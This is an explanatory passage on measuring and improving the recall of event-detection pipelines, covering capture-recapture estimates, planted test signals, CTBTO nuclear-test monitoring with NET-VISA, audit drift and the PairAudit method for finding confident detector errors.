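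A low elusion rate can be misleading when relevant items are rare. In the running example, the system misses 40% of all important events, even though only 0.004% of the rejected events are important. The team has to convert the elusion rate into a number of misses and compare it with the number of important events the system found.

### Comparing two detectors

Another check, capture-recapture, comes from biologists who wanted to count animals they couldn't see all at once. Suppose the main system finds 60 important events in a day and a second detector finds 50, with 30 found by both. The second detector caught 30 of the first one's 60 events, so its recall seems to be 50%. If it also caught 50% of all important events, there must have been 100:

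Total = found by first × found by second / found by both = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together, the detectors found 80 different events, so about 20 escaped both. Someone had to confirm the second detector's findings to get this figure, but nobody had to search the rejected stream at random.

The calculation assumes that the detectors' errors are independent, meaning that an event missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the other. The table shows what happens if this is wrong. The true number of important events is 100 in every row.

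| Events found by both | Estimated total | Estimated misses by both | Actual misses by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 67 | 2 | 35 |
| 30 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 150 | 60 | 10 |

The first row describes the dangerous case, which is probably also the most common. Almost any detector finds strong signals more easily than weak ones, so two detectors tend to find and miss the same events. The team would then conclude that it had missed almost nothing.

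C. Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming faced this problem in 1949, when they estimated how many births and deaths had gone unrecorded in an area near Calcutta. They compared the official registers with a house-to-house survey. Since some kinds of birth or death might be missing from both, they divided the population into smaller groups of similar people and made a separate estimate for each. A monitoring team could likewise make separate estimates for weak and strong signals, or for quiet and noisy sensors. This reduces the problem, but events that neither detector can register still won't appear in any group.

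### Planting test signals

A team with too few known events to measure recall can plant test signals in the data. If it plants 100 and the system catches 90, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 95%. An audit of the rejected stream would need a huge number of reviews to reach this precision.

On 16 September 2010, the LIGO and Virgo detectors, which look for gravitational waves, recorded what seemed to be two dense objects merging. Scientists nicknamed the signal the "Big Dog" because it appeared to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. They estimated that noise would produce such a convincing signal only about once in 7,000 years, and spent months checking it and drafting a paper. In March 2011, the project's leaders opened a sealed envelope and revealed that a small group had secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate a signal.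 Members knew such tests could happen, but not when.

This blind injection tested everything from the instruments to the scientists' judgement. It showed that the project could recognise an event of this kind, but a single signal couldn't show how often it would do so. Researchers measure that by adding large numbers of simulated signals to the recorded data. Secret tests can also cause confusion. When LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, many members suspected another test, and the leaders had to confirm that it wasn't one.

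Airport security routinely uses planted signals. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags, a method called threat image projection. A screener who reports the threat learns that it was a test, and the software records both hits and misses. But the picture goes straight to the screener, so the test doesn't measure whether an earlier stage would have removed a real threat. A team has to plant signals at the start of a pipeline to measure the recall of the whole pipeline.

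Every test with planted signals assumes that real events are about as easy to find as the artificial ones. Screeners may recognise pictures they have seen before, which makes their recall look better than it is. These tests also can't measure how well the system finds kinds of event that the designers left out, such as variable stars in the Rubin test.

### How analysts correct the nuclear-test bulletins

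Nuclear-test monitoring is unusual because people search for missed events every day. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna collects data from stations around the world that monitor ground vibrations, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, or airborne radioactive material. The treaty has not entered into force, but the network is already running and had 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

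*Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lists of events relate to each other. Software produces three lists, at one, four and six hours after the data arrive. Analysts correct the events in the last list, reject those they consider false and search for events that the software missed. The result is the Late Event Bulletin. Events that enough stations have detected go on to the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which member states receive.

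About 20% of the events in the Late Event Bulletin are not on the automatic list, so analysts must have added them. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre*, give a figure of about 17% for the final Reviewed Event Bulletin. Most of the added events are below magnitude 4.0, and missed events are often in regions with high background noise. These misses matter because a small or muffled nuclear test could also produce a weak signal.

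Analysts remove even more events than they add. Between July 2018 and July 2019, about 56% of the events on the automatic list had no match in the Reviewed Event Bulletin, though some of these were real events too weak to meet the bulletin's criteria. For 2013, the automatic list had 54,327 events and the Late Event Bulletin had 42,782. If analysts added a fifth of the events in the Late Event Bulletin, they kept about 34,000 automatic events and rejected or merged the other 20,000 (37%).

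These figures measure the software against the analysts. But the analysts start from the software's list and do not search all the data systematically, so they may also miss events that are hard for the software to detect. The software's true recall is therefore probably lower than a comparison with the bulletins suggests.

### The effect of NET-VISA

A second program, NET-VISA, has shown that analysts miss some events. The older software, Global Association, looks for combinations of station detections that could come from one place and time. NET-VISA uses Bayesian statistics to look for the set of events that best explains all the detections together. It accounts for how likely each station was to pick up an event of a given size and how often stations produce false detections.

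In an early trial, two analysts re-examined three days of data that had already been through the normal review. NET-VISA proposed 116 additional events, and the analysts accepted 42 of them. Only six were strong enough for the Reviewed Event Bulletin, but the older software and the first human review had missed all 42.

Since January 2018, analysts have used NET-VISA as an extra search tool after they finish the automatic list. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared 1,200 days after this change with two earlier periods of the same length. The number of events in the Late Event Bulletin rose by 4.6%, or about seven a day, and the number that analysts found by searching rose by 17.9%. Natural earthquake activity also differed between the periods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of NET-VISA exactly. But the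 older software's list became slightly shorter in the last period, so more earthquakes are unlikely to have caused the increase.

Ali and colleagues note that the two programs work from the same station detections. Neither program can use a signal that the software at the stations does not pick up, so their errors are not independent, and a capture-recapture estimate based on them would be too low.

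NET-VISA also learns from past bulletins, which could bring back the selective labels problem. It learns how stations behave from events that analysts accepted, most of which the older software had proposed. It also uses a map of past earthquakes, which lowers the probability it assigns to an event in a quiet region, where a secret test might take place. The developers therefore gave every location some chance of an event. The signals from North Korea's 2013 test were so clear that the map hardly affected the test's score, though it could matter more for a weaker event. When Arora, Arora and colleagues treated all locations as equally likely, NET-VISA matched more of the analysts' events but also produced very many spurious ones.

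In 2025, the working group that oversees verification approved NET-VISA's list as the starting point for the analysts' review, in place of the older software's list. CTBTO calls this a major advance in automated detection. It should save analysts time, because they would have fewer events to add by hand. But dropping the older program altogether would remove a useful way to find events that NET-VISA misses. Keeping it running in the background for comparison would take few resources.

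### When an old audit no longer applies

An audit describes the pipeline as it was when people drew the sample. The system in the earlier comparison of two reviewers flags 755 of 10,000 events at its halfway threshold and misses about seven of the 100 important ones. If a sensor then ages and the scores of important events fall by half a standard deviation, the system misses about 16, but the number of alerts falls by only about nine, too few for anyone to notice in the daily totals.

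Under a formal rule, CTBTO reviews a station's certification again if a renovation or new equipment significantly affects what the station can detect. In 2025, it did this for ten stations and one system that measures radioactive gases.

Conditions can also change without any work on the equipment. *Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System* (Kværna, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that continuously estimates the weakest event the main seismic network could detect. This limit varies considerably by place and over time. An audit from a quiet month may therefore overstate performance in a stormy one, and a good average can hide a region where the network can detect very little.

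The effect of a fixed rule can change greatly as the system around it changes. In 2002, 4% of the events in the Late Event Bulletin failed the criteria for the Reviewed Event Bulletin. By 2022, the share had risen to 26%, as the network gained stations and analysts could build more events from weak signals. An estimate based on a 2002 check of the criteria would have been far too low for the number of events they excluded in 2022.

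Frequent retraining can cause problems of its own. NET-VISA used to relearn its assumptions about stations every week from the previous 60 days of data. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) describe a switch to learning them from about five to ten years of data, which should make the results more consistent. In their test, NET-VISA found 78% of reference events, up from 77%. With the longer period, a few unusual weeks affect the system less, but the system probably also adapts more slowly when a station gets new equipment. Shashkin and colleagues judge the results with a measure that counts a missed event as roughly ten times as bad as a false one.

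A small, regular audit can reveal such changes sooner than a large one every few years. Planted test signals are especially useful because the team can reuse the same ones each month and see whether recall has fallen.

### Looking for errors the model is sure about

New kinds of event can also make an old audit obsolete. A detector that has never seen a certain type of cyberattack may label it harmless with high confidence. The attack then scores far below the threshold, so an audit of cases near the threshold won't find it. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) proposes a way to find such errors within a fixed review budget.

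Reviewers usually check the cases the detector is least certain about. PairAudit adds a second list of cases that look odd in context. For example, if a computer labelled harmless communicates mostly with computers labelled malicious, its label may be wrong. The method also accounts for the type of computer, because this pattern may be normal for a shared server. Cases from the second list can then replace up to a third of the usual queue.

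Reviewers test this proposal first. They check randomly chosen pairs, each made up of a case from the second list and the case it would replace, and note which of the two the detector got wrong. If a statistical model gives at least a 95% chance that the remaining replacements will correct more errors, the team adopts them. If the chance falls below 5%, or the result is still unclear when the testing allowance runs out, the team keeps the usual queue. Every case checked in the test counts towards the budget.

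Tao and Jiang tried this on four security datasets, each with one type of attack that was absent from the detector's training data. The table shows how many of the detector's errors reviewers would have corrected, on average, by checking 10% of the cases. Trust Score is an older method that ranks cases by how well they match known examples of the predicted class.

| Dataset and new attack | Least certain cases first | PairAudit | Trust Score |
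|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, Fuzzers | 225 | 328 | 201 |
| CICIDS2017, DoS Hulk | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
| X-IIoTID, RDOS | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| TON_IoT, XSS | 383 | 463 | 550 |

PairAudit beat the usual queue on all four datasets and used only 5% to 7% of the budget to reach its decision. Trust Score corrected more errors on two of them but did worse than the usual queue on the other two. With PairAudit, reviewers on X-IIoTID corrected 461 more errors on the new attack but about 121 fewer on familiar cases.

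The test of pairs was useful on a dataset of physics researchers, where the second list was bad. PairAudit rejected the list after 66 reviews every time and corrected 1,097 errors, compared with 1,120 for the usual queue. Adopting the list without testing it would have corrected only 863.

These results come from datasets that the researchers chose in retrospect, with simulated reviewers who never made a mistake. A corrected false alarm counted as much as a corrected miss. Errors were also much more common than in the running example. Even in the test where the new attack was rarest, the detector was wrong in 0.5% of all cases, more than 100 times the share of misses in the example's rejected stream. With as few misses as in the example, nearly every pair would be a tie, and PairAudit would have little to base a decision on.

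PairAudit can't replace a random audit either. It searches where errors are predicted, so the number it finds doesn't show how many remain. A team with a limited budget could use it to correct errors and reserve some reviews for a random sample.

### What to change after an audit

For each miss, a team first needs to know which stage lost the event. Rambolamanana and colleagues wrote scripts to pick out every event analysts had added and store it in a separate database, so that they could look for causes and adjust the software's settings. Ali and Alamneh use the pattern of missed events to find weaknesses in how the software detects signals, times them and links them to an event. They also use it to identify the stations whose data matter most for finding missed events, which can help guide maintenance spending.

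Misses just below the threshold are a reason to consider lowering it. In the weighted audit above, reviewers found three important events among 900, or one in 300. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a group is worth reviewing when at least one event in 1,001 is important. The estimated rate is higher than that, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 1,450 to one in 100, so the evidence isn't quite strong enough. If a second sample of the same size also contained three, the combined interval would be about one in 820 to one in 140, and the case for a lower threshold would be good.

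The team would still need people to review the extra findings. If reviewers could handle only 40 more a day, the team could lower the threshold slightly and use the audit result to argue for more staff. Or it could raise the threshold for another group of findings that has proved nearly worthless.

Lowering the threshold does not recover events that a suppression rule removed before scoring. If several misses come from one muted sensor, the team should change or end the muting. A sudden change in the number of events a rule removes is also worth investigating, as it was with the ozone data. If a rule hides many events but audits never find a miss among them, the team can keep the rule and audit it less often, but should not stop auditing it.

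Misses with very low scores usually mean the model lacks examples or measurements of that kind of event. The team can add the audited cases to the training data, weighted to reflect how it chose them. It should keep some out of training for testing, because a model will do well on cases it has learned from.

Before a changed threshold, rule or model goes live, the team can run the stored misses through it to check that it now catches them. This test covers only known errors. To learn whether overall recall has improved, the team has to draw a new audit sample from what the changed pipeline rejects.
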